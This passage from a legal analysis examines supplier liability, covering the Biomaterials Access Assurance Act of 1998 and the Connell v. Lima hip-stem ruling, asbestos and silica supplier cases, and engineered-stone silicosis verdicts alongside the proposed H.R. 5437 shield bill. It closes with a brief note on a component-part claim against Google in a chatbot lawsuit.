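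Opponents doubted that patients would go without implants. Dow Corning had announced in 1992 that it would stop supplying medical silicone, but the FDA wrote in May 1997 that other suppliers had replaced it and that no shortage of critical products had followed. Five Democrats on the Judiciary Committee, including John Conyers and Jerrold Nadler, dissented from its report, citing a register of medical devices that still listed several makers for almost every implant supposedly at risk. The register is weaker evidence than the FDA's letter, because a device maker can stay listed while it uses up its stockpile. The record shows that suppliers were leaving and that device makers had to look for substitutes, but not that any implant had become unavailable to patients.

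In 1996, President Clinton vetoed a broad product liability bill that contained an early version of the Act. He supported the aim but objected that the bill protected suppliers who knew, or should have known, that their material was unsuitable. The Act's sponsors responded by adding a way to bring a negligent supplier back into a case after trial. Lieberman also dropped a requirement that the evidence of negligence be "clear and convincing". According to The Gray Sheet's *Biomaterials legislation*, a second broad bill failed in the Senate on July 9, 1998. ProPublica's *H.R.872* lists 136 cosponsors from both parties for the separate biomaterials bill, which passed the House on July 29 and the Senate the next day. Clinton signed it on August 13.

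Congress gave its reasons for the Act in 17 findings, codified at 21 U.S.C. § 1601. It found that implants account for a tiny share of the market for most of the materials used in them, that litigation costs were among the reasons suppliers had stopped selling, and that foreign suppliers were also refusing to sell for some American devices. It found that new suppliers were unlikely to invest in such a small market. It also found that courts generally did not require suppliers to evaluate a device's safety or warn consumers about it. Its main aim was to end suits against suppliers sooner and more cheaply. In the last finding, Congress wrote that the Act's protections "do not protect negligent suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with the sections that follow.

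### Who and what the Act covers

Section 1602 of the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) defines a biomaterials supplier as a company that directly or indirectly supplies a raw material or component part for making an implant. A raw material must have a generic use and be usable in something other than an implant. A component part is "a manufactured piece of an implant".

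The Act defines an implant as a medical device that its manufacturer intends to be placed in a body cavity for at least 30 days. A device that touches internal tissue or bodily fluids through a surgical opening for a shorter time also counts, as do sutures. Baxter Healthcare had wanted Congress to include intravenous equipment and catheters, but the final bill left them out. The White House had asked whether anyone had sued over the materials in those products and was told that no one had.

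Congress excluded most breast implant suits from the Act by defining "claimant" to leave out anyone who alleges harm from the silicone gel or silicone envelope of a gel-filled breast implant. Suppliers in those suits have to rely on the common law defenses. Nobody may tell a jury about this exclusion. The committee explained that several major studies had found no significant connection between these implants and connective tissue disease, but that the FDA had not fully settled its view. The dissenters saw no reason to treat these women differently from patients with silicone in a jaw or hip implant. The committee's explanation does not really answer them, because any doubt about the safety of silicone would apply to those patients too.

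Section 1603 applies the Act to suits in state and federal courts under any legal theory. The Act overrides conflicting state law, but a supplier keeps any other defense, including the component parts doctrine. Hospitals can still sue over a damaged implant or lost business, and device makers can still sue for breach of contract. Nadler complained that everyone could sue a negligent supplier "except the poor patients".

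### How a supplier gets out of a case

Section 1604 protects a biomaterials supplier from liability to patients, with three exceptions. The supplier can still be liable:

- as the manufacturer, if it registered with the federal government as a device maker and listed the implant, or should have done so;
- as a seller, if it resold the implant after the manufacturer first sold it, or arranged under contract to transfer it directly to the patient;
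- for supplying material or parts that did not match the contract or the applicable specifications, if this caused the injury.

A patient who thinks a supplier should have registered can ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services for a ruling, and the court must pause the case against that supplier in the meantime. A supplier can also be liable if it shares an owner with a manufacturer or seller that cannot pay, or if its product fails to meet specifications. These include specifications the supplier accepted, published or gave to its buyer, and some that it filed with the government. None of these exceptions depends on what the supplier knew about the danger.

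Section 1605 lets the supplier ask for dismissal at the start of the case. The patient must normally have sued the implant's manufacturer too. While the request is pending, the court halts discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. The court can still allow discovery about its jurisdiction or the specifications. The judge then decides using only the written claims and sworn statements, or treats the request as a motion for summary judgment if there is a real dispute about the specifications.

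Section 1606 allows a court to bring a dismissed supplier back if the patient or the manufacturer files a motion within 90 days after final judgment in the patient's action against the manufacturer. The court must find, based on the trial record, that the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the injury. If the patient filed the motion, the court must also find that the remaining defendants probably cannot pay the full damages. If the manufacturer filed it, the supplier's fault must also justify reducing what the manufacturer owes. The supplier can then add its own evidence, and the court decides its liability under ordinary law.

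Suppose a company sells polyethylene resin to a manufacturer that molds it into the lining of hip implants. A lining wears out early, and the patient sues both companies. The resin maker also sells to pipe factories, has never had to register as a device maker and has never sold an implant. Under the Act, it is a biomaterials supplier, and it could be liable only under the exception for materials that fail to meet specifications.

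If the resin met its specification, the court must dismiss the resin maker, even if the company had an unpublished study showing that the resin wears badly in joints. The patient then wins $1 million from the manufacturer, which can pay only $300,000, so she asks the court to bring the resin maker back into the case. The study will help her only if it is in the trial record, but she had little chance to obtain documents from the resin maker. If the court agrees to her request, the resin maker can still argue that the component parts doctrine protects it.

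Now suppose the contract set a minimum molecular weight and the batch fell below it. The patient can seek evidence about the batch straight away. She must show that the resin probably failed the specification and that this failure caused the wear. If her evidence could convince a reasonable jury, the resin maker stays in the case, and she does not need to wait for a judgment against the manufacturer. But if the lining wore out because the surgeon positioned it badly, the resin maker wins despite the faulty batch.

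### Connell and the hip stem

In *Connell v. Lima Corporate* (2021), the Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to decide who counts as a biomaterials supplier. Lima, an Italian company, sold hip stems to DJO, an American device maker. Each stem consisted of a piece that fits inside the thigh bone, an angled neck and a screw holding them together. DJO obtained FDA clearance, sterilized and packaged the stems, and sold them essentially unchanged. In 2011, a surgeon in Idaho implanted one in Jeffrey Connell, along with a metal ball, a shell and a liner that Lima had not supplied. The stem broke three years later. Connell and his wife sued both companies and settled with DJO after discovery. Lima then moved for summary judgment under the Act.

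The Connells argued that the stem was itself an implant, since Lima made it to go into a patient. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the stem could not work without the other parts. It read the Act's definition of an implant to mean a device that the manufacturer intends to be implanted on its own. Under the Connells' reading, every piece of a hip replacement would be an implant, and the separate category of component parts would have no purpose. The court added that a company could not gain protection by sending a finished device to someone else for repackaging.

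The Connells also argued that a component part must have significant uses outside implants, and a hip stem has none. The Act mentions such uses, but only after the words "such term includes", which the court took to introduce an example. The court's reading fits the wording better, but the House Judiciary Committee had read the definition as the Connells did. Its report described a component part as having significant non-implant uses "by definition". The Act's findings also describe suppliers that sell general-purpose goods and earn little from medicine, whereas Lima made hip stems for the medical market. The court replied that suppliers like Lima are evidence of the Act's success in encouraging trade in parts, but one Italian company's sales are weak evidence of that.

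The Connells had also asked to bring Lima back under section 1606. The trial judge refused because a settlement was not a final judgment against DJO. The Ninth Circuit refused because the section refers to "the remaining defendants", and none remained after DJO settled and the trial court dismissed Lima. The judges acknowledged that the phrase was imprecise and that either reading was plausible. The Connells warned that suppliers could wait for a patient to settle before using the Act. The court thought this unlikely, since a supplier would have to pay for full discovery first, but Lima had waited in this way, whatever its motive. A patient who wants to be able to bring the supplier back should therefore get a ruling on its status before settling with the manufacturer.

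Trial courts had already reached similar results. The Ninth Circuit listed rulings that treated suppliers of femoral heads and necks, metal castings and pelvic mesh as biomaterials suppliers. Boranian (2021), a defense lawyer, wrote that he came across the Act in his searches only about once every year or two, but welcomed *Connell* as "strong and clear protection". Rogers, Fornadel and Crolley (2021), in *Connell v. Lima Corporate and the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, agreed that the court had read the Act expansively, but judged that the Act had played a minor role in device litigation overall.

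### How the Act differs from the common law

The committee described the Act as generally codifying the common law, but the two treat a supplier's knowledge differently. Kearse's ruling on Teflon left open a claim by a patient who could prove that the supplier knew of the danger, and Hood let claims against Dow Corning proceed partly because the company had not shared its test results. Under the Act, a supplier can win dismissal despite such evidence, and its knowledge becomes relevant only if the patient reaches section 1606.

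The difference is even greater for a defective part. Under the Restatement (Third), the supplier of a defective component is liable for the harm the defect causes, but under the Act a biomaterials supplier escapes liability if the part met its specifications, even if the design was bad. This could have mattered to the Connells, because the piece that broke was the one Lima supplied. The Act also does not require a court to consider whether the supplier substantially participated in designing the finished product, so a supplier that helps design an implant keeps its protection unless it falls within one of the three exceptions.

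The Act also eases the supplier's burden of proof. In Massachusetts, a company using the bulk supplier doctrine must show that it adequately warned its buyer and had reason to rely on that buyer. Under the Act, a company seeking dismissal as a biomaterials supplier has to show neither. Instead, the patient must submit a sworn statement disproving that status or establish one of the exceptions.

The cost of litigation was the main reason for the Act. Boranian considers quicker relief its chief advantage, because the common law defenses often required expensive discovery. A supplier gets that advantage only if it files its motion early. Lima, for example, went through full discovery before it won.

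### When the manufacturer cannot pay

The case for the Act is convincing where the supplier would have won anyway. A patient loses little when a court dismisses a hopeless claim after two months instead of four years, and device makers keep a source of material. The dissenters suggested that device makers could instead insure suppliers or promise to cover their legal costs. Some suppliers were already asking for such terms, but Kaiser testified that most device makers would struggle to meet them. A promise to cover costs is also worth little if the device maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did.

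Vitek's bankruptcy left Doty with no solvent manufacturer to sue. He told the subcommittee that DuPont had known its Teflon was unsuitable for implants and should be held responsible. The committee replied that a manufacturer's bankruptcy creates no new duty for its suppliers. That answer is fair for a blameless supplier, but it doesn't help a patient harmed by a supplier's fault. Lieberman had promised more, telling the Senate that patients could bring suppliers back into the lawsuit when the other defendants were bankrupt or otherwise unable to pay, so that anyone who could prove a supplier's fault would still be compensated.

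The dissenters objected that a patient would have to try the case twice, and that limits on discovery could keep evidence of the supplier's fault out of the first trial. Section 1606 also requires a final judgment in an action against the manufacturer, which the patient may never get if the manufacturer is bankrupt, because federal law generally stops lawsuits against bankrupt companies. The Act lets her sue a supplier alone if the law bars her claim against the manufacturer, but that supplier can still win dismissal. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether she could then bring the supplier back into the case. If she cannot, section 1606 helps patients whose manufacturer runs short of money after a trial, but not those whose manufacturer is already bankrupt. Congress could fix this by letting a patient bring back a negligent supplier once her claim in the manufacturer's bankruptcy has gone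 unpaid.

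## Limits and new disputes since 2016

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act protects only companies that supply implant makers. Other suppliers still depend on the common law defenses, and since 2016 courts in California and New York have limited those defenses where the supplied material itself made someone ill. Hundreds of suits over kitchen countertops now raise the question of how far those limits extend, and a bill in Congress would stop the suits.

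### Raw asbestos and the two-part test

The California Supreme Court, in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), considered what a seller of raw asbestos owed to a man who handled the finished product. In the 1970s the broker Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, from a South African mining company to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Special Electric earned a commission and never took possession of the mineral. Johns-Manville recycled scrap from other products into its Transite cement pipe, so the pipe contained traces of crocidolite. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the dusty, unlabeled pipe between 1969 and 1979. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

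A jury found the broker, Special Electric, liable for negligence and failure to warn. It assigned 18 percent of the fault to Special Electric, 49 percent to Johns-Manville and 33 percent to others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville, which had known of asbestos hazards since the 1930s, ran its own research department and owned one of the world's largest asbestos mines. The trial judge agreed and granted judgment notwithstanding the verdict.

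The bulk supplier doctrine did not protect the broker because the version California adopted in *Artiglio* covers only materials that are not inherently dangerous. The court traced this condition to the component parts doctrine, which does not protect the seller of a defective part. A dangerous product sold without adequate warnings is defective even if, like a mineral, nobody designed it. A supplier of raw asbestos therefore has a duty to warn both its buyer and the people who later encounter the asbestos in finished goods.

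The supplier can meet that duty through the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, which the court formally adopted. The supplier must prove that it gave the buyer adequate warnings, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people downstream. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on factors much like those Kiser drew from comment n. A company selling something extremely dangerous may have to ask about its buyer's warning practices. It can give weight to the buyer's own legal duty to warn, but cannot ignore known facts suggesting that the buyer will fail to warn.

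Special Electric had not proved either part. Johns-Manville knew about the dangers of asbestos in general, but no evidence showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. Special Electric did not try to show at trial that it had relied on Johns-Manville, and nothing in their dealings suggested that it had. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s. The court held that the trial judge should not have set the verdict aside.

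The second part of the test is stricter than Kiser's reasoning in the Lynchburg Foundry case. Under *Webb*, a buyer's expertise may not be enough without some evidence that the supplier relied on it. That evidence can be circumstantial, since direct proof is hard to find decades after a sale. The *Webb* court left open whether the same principles apply to claims by a buyer's employees, who were the plaintiffs in the Lynchburg case.

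Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Ming Chin, agreed that the verdict should stand but objected to the first part of the test, which allows a supplier to give no warning if it knows only that the buyer *should* be aware of the danger. The majority had taken this standard from a 2008 case in which a certified air-conditioning technician sued an equipment maker. Cantil-Sakauye reasoned that a maker cannot check what every technician remembers from training, but a supplier can easily put a warning in a sales contract. Assuming that the buyer knew the danger was also unreliable in the case of Johns-Manville, because its mine produced chrysotile, a much less toxic type of asbestos. If every company in a supply chain may assume that the next one knows of the danger, none of them has to give a warning.

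This objection is persuasive. The two sides differ only over a supplier that neither warned its buyer nor knew that the buyer was aware of the danger, and warning a direct customer takes almost no effort. The majority's rule makes more sense for old sales. A supplier sued forty years later may have lost its record of what it told the buyer, but the buyer's expertise may still be easy to prove.

### Workers hurt by the material itself

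A month later, the same court decided *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (California Supreme Court, 2016). Flavio Ramos had worked for more than thirty years at Supreme Castings, a metal foundry, making molds and operating machines. He developed pulmonary fibrosis, scarring of the lungs, and blamed fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster, sand, limestone and marble. He sued the companies that sold these materials to the foundry.

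The suppliers relied on *Maxton v. Western States Metals* (2012), in which a California appeals court applied *Artiglio* to the claims of a worker who fell ill while working around metal that his employer cut, ground and welded. The trial judge followed *Maxton* and dismissed the case before either side had presented evidence.

The California Supreme Court unanimously disapproved *Maxton*. The component parts doctrine protects suppliers when a defect in the finished product causes the harm, but Ramos blamed the materials rather than the castings, and he had used the materials as the suppliers intended. According to his complaint, the suppliers knew how the foundry would use their materials and had designed some of them for its process. Hanson had already rejected a similar argument from Badger Mining in Minnesota.

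The ruling removed one defense but did not make the suppliers liable. Ramos still had to prove a design defect or a failure to warn, and the suppliers could still argue that they had properly relied on Supreme Castings to warn its workers.

New York's Appellate Division also limited that argument in *Rickicki v Borden Chem* (2018). Two men had developed silicosis at a plant in Olean where their employer, Dexter, made electronic components and other materials. Dexter's suppliers sold silica in bags, and there was evidence that the men had handled the bags before any of the bags carried warnings. In a 2009 appeal, the court had sent the case back because it was unclear whether Dexter understood that crystalline silica is more dangerous than amorphous silica. The suppliers then gathered evidence that Dexter did understand this, and won summary judgment again.

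The court reversed by three votes to two. It declined to recognize the sophisticated intermediary doctrine on these facts. It held that an employer's knowledge is not a complete defense but only evidence of whether the supplier met its duty to warn, which is usually a question for a jury. Printing a warning on the bags would have been a minimal burden.

The two dissenters replied that the silica became a bulk product once it left the bags, and that Dexter, which had required masks since 1970, was in the best position to protect its workers. They also complained that the court had changed its approach after directing the parties to investigate Dexter's knowledge. The suppliers had reason to feel misled, but that does not affect which rule is better. The majority's point about the bags is stronger, because the men handled the bags, unlike the Lynchburg workers.

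### Engineered stone slabs

These rules now matter most for engineered stone, a manufactured countertop material sold as quartz. Slab makers sell it, often through distributors, to workshops called fabricators, whose workers cut, grind and polish it. The dust can cause silicosis in people in their twenties and thirties. *House Bill Would Authorize Up to $50 Million for Silicosis Care* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a California study that counted 592 cases among countertop workers from 2019 through June 2026. These workers sue the manufacturers because they cannot sue their employers (Barab, *California moves to ban silica countertops*, 2026).

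A slab falls between a bulk material and a finished product. Unlike loose sand, it has a manufacturer that chose its ingredients and can label it. But it becomes a countertop only after a fabricator cuts it.

The makers argue that a slab is safe when it leaves the factory and that unlawful cutting causes the harm. Under *Artiglio*, this would help show that the material is not inherently dangerous. After *Ramos*, a California court should not reach the question of inherent danger, because the claims are about dust from cutting the slab, which is an intended use, and not about a defective countertop. The makers can still argue that dry cutting without ventilation is misuse, but that argument is about who caused the illness and is not a component parts defense.

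The sophisticated intermediary defense is more relevant, but a supplier will often find it harder to prove when the buyer is a countertop shop than when it is a foundry with its own safety department. In the first trial, one of the men who ran the shops had signed a form acknowledging safety materials from the slab maker Caesarstone, including a video about silicosis, but denied seeing them. A co-worker testified that the workers had not known about the disease. The signed form helps show that Caesarstone gave a warning, but it does not show that Caesarstone could reasonably expect the shop to pass the warning on.

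### The verdicts

That first trial ended in Los Angeles in August 2024. Gustavo Reyes Gonzalez, 34, had needed a double lung transplant after years of cutting slabs. The jury set his damages at $52,437,366 (PR Newswire, *Historic Verdict in Los Angeles, California*, 2024). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury finds stone companies at fault in lawsuit by countertop cutter*, jurors put 15 percent of the fault on Caesarstone USA, 10 percent on the Minnesota manufacturer Cambria, 2.5 percent on the distributor Color Marble and 2.5 percent on Reyes Gonzalez himself. They put the remaining 70 percent on "others", which the industry took to mean his workplaces.

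The companies will not have to pay the full amount. Law360 reported a judgment of $23,522,788.70 against two manufacturers (*2 Companies To Pay More Than $23.52M For Silicosis Injury*, 2024). The judge had already granted Color Marble judgment notwithstanding the verdict, citing procedural points and a lack of substantial evidence (Stone Update, *Color Marble Dropped from Silicosis Case*). Color Marble had argued that nothing proved Reyes Gonzalez had worked on its slabs.

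In February 2026, an appeals panel affirmed a judgment notwithstanding the verdict for a countertop supplier. Mealey's reported a total verdict of $75,960,154.70 in *Panel Affirms JNOV For Countertop Supplier Following Verdict Of More Than $75M* (2026). That total equals the jury's award to Reyes Gonzalez plus the later judgment, so the supplier is almost certainly Color Marble and the total counts some damages twice. If so, the decision probably concerned the evidence against one distributor and did little to clarify the supplier defenses.

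Caesarstone won a trial in Torrance, California, in 2025. The Daily Journal's *Stone countertop makers get jury win in case claiming liability for silicosis* (2025) reported that the judge had removed the failure-to-warn claim before the jury deliberated. Jurors found no design defect or negligence, so they did not reach the company's three affirmative defenses.

In April 2026, a Denver jury decided the first case outside California. It awarded $16.8 million to Tyler Jordan, who had worked for a decade in his family's shop, and another $600,000 to his wife. Schwartrzkopf reported in *Colorado Jury Awards Silicosis Victim $16.8 Million* that the jury placed 63 percent of the fault on the shop, 32 percent on Cambria, 3 percent on Hyundai L&C USA and 2 percent on Jordan. Brayton Purcell (2026), a law firm that represents countertop workers, announced a total of $17,450,000, probably because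 it included the wife's award.

The Denver jurors found no design defect. They held Cambria and Hyundai liable because the companies had misrepresented the character or quality of their stone, and Jordan and the shop had reasonably relied on those claims. This resembles the evidence against Dow Corning, whose buyers had relied on its assurances about silicone. Cambria planned to appeal and, like Caesarstone, was already appealing the Los Angeles verdict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cambria Shares Fault in Colorado Silica Dust Trial, Jury Finds*.

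Two more California juries found for workers' families in August 2026. Brayton Purcell (2026) announced that a Santa Monica jury assessed $47,035,380 in a case against the distributor Dal-Tile over the death of Wilmer Ruben Martinez Paredes. A Los Angeles jury awarded $7.1 million to the family of a man who died at 46, according to Mealey's *Countertop Fabricator's Family Secures $7.1 Million Verdict In Silica Exposure Case* (2026). That jury put only 3 percent of the fault on the defendants still in the case, so the size of an award is not a reliable measure of how much a jury blamed the stone companies.

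### A bill to end the suits

In September 2025, Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 5437, the *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Stone Slab Products Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). As introduced, the bill would bar any suit, in state or federal court, against a manufacturer or seller of stone slabs for injuries related to another company's fabrication of them, and would require courts to dismiss such cases already pending. It covers natural stone, porcelain and glass as well as quartz, and its definition of a seller includes importers, distributors and retailers. Its findings state that slabs "are not inherently dangerous".

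Supporters argue that the party in control should bear liability. McClintock (2026), in *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Stone Slab Products Act, HR 5437*, blamed "sweat shops" that break safety laws to undercut competitors. At a January hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), Cambria's chief legal officer, Rebecca Shult, said the company faced about 400 suits and a single trial could cost millions of dollars. She testified that its own fabrication workers had cut more than 650,000 quartz slabs with no reported cases of occupational disease. Gary Talwar, whose family's distribution business does not sell to fabricators, said the business faced 65 suits.

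Cambria's record is good evidence that a well-equipped company can cut quartz safely, but weaker evidence that small shops can or that slab makers may reasonably rely on them to do so. David Michaels, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), told the hearing that 54 percent of California's fabrication shops had reported silicosis cases. He argued that manufacturers knew customers were misusing their product and did nothing to stop it, and that lawsuits give them a reason to switch to safer materials such as recycled glass, which several already sell in Australia, where the government has banned engineered stone.

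Supporters also warned that the suits would drive production abroad. Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing, said foreign manufacturers were beyond the courts' reach. Yet Caesarstone's overseas manufacturing company was a defendant in the Torrance trial.

The American Tort Reform Association argued in its *Letter to House Judiciary Committee* that a defendant is generally liable only if it was the proximate cause of an injury, meaning a cause close enough to justify liability. But an injury can have more than one proximate cause, and juries in Los Angeles and Denver divided the fault accordingly. McClintock said workers could still seek relief from those responsible for unsafe workplaces. For most workers, that would mean workers' compensation, which many sick countertop cutters have had trouble obtaining, according to the Los Angeles Times.

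H.R. 5437 is much broader than the 1998 Act, which leaves the patient a claim against the implant's manufacturer. The bill would protect the slab's manufacturer and every later seller, leaving only the employer, whom the worker usually cannot sue. As introduced, it also lacks the 1998 Act's exceptions and its procedure for bringing a negligent supplier back into the case. It would bar suits even over a contaminated slab, a concealed danger or a false statement about safety, so it would have blocked the Denver verdict.

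The economic argument for the 1998 Act does not apply well to slab makers either. Countertops are a main market for them, while implants were a minor one for DuPont, so slab makers have more reason to study the dangers of cutting their product and can spread the cost over far more sales. A narrower bill could protect distributors that never alter a slab or make claims about it, while leaving manufacturers liable for inadequate warnings.

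The House Judiciary Committee amended the bill and approved it 16 to 7 on June 3, 2026, according to CongressDocket (2026). The vote followed party lines, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Liability Shield for Engineered Stone Makers Advances in House* (2026). Three weeks later, Waguespack (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute in *Support for H.R. 5437*, urged the full House to support the bill. The House does not appear to have voted on it since, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027. A separate House bill, H.R. 10798, would authorize up to $50 million for silicosis care without requiring proof of who was at fault.

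### A component-part claim over a chatbot

The component parts doctrine has also come up in a suit over AI software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who used it heavily, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had provided technology and other help for the service.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the component-part claim against Google to proceed. Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the service. As in *Ramos*, the judge decided only whether the complaint stated a valid claim. General Electric had defeated a similar theory in the silicone cases, but only at summary judgment, when the court could examine the evidence. Garcia's case did not reach that stage because the parties agreed to settle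 in January 2026.
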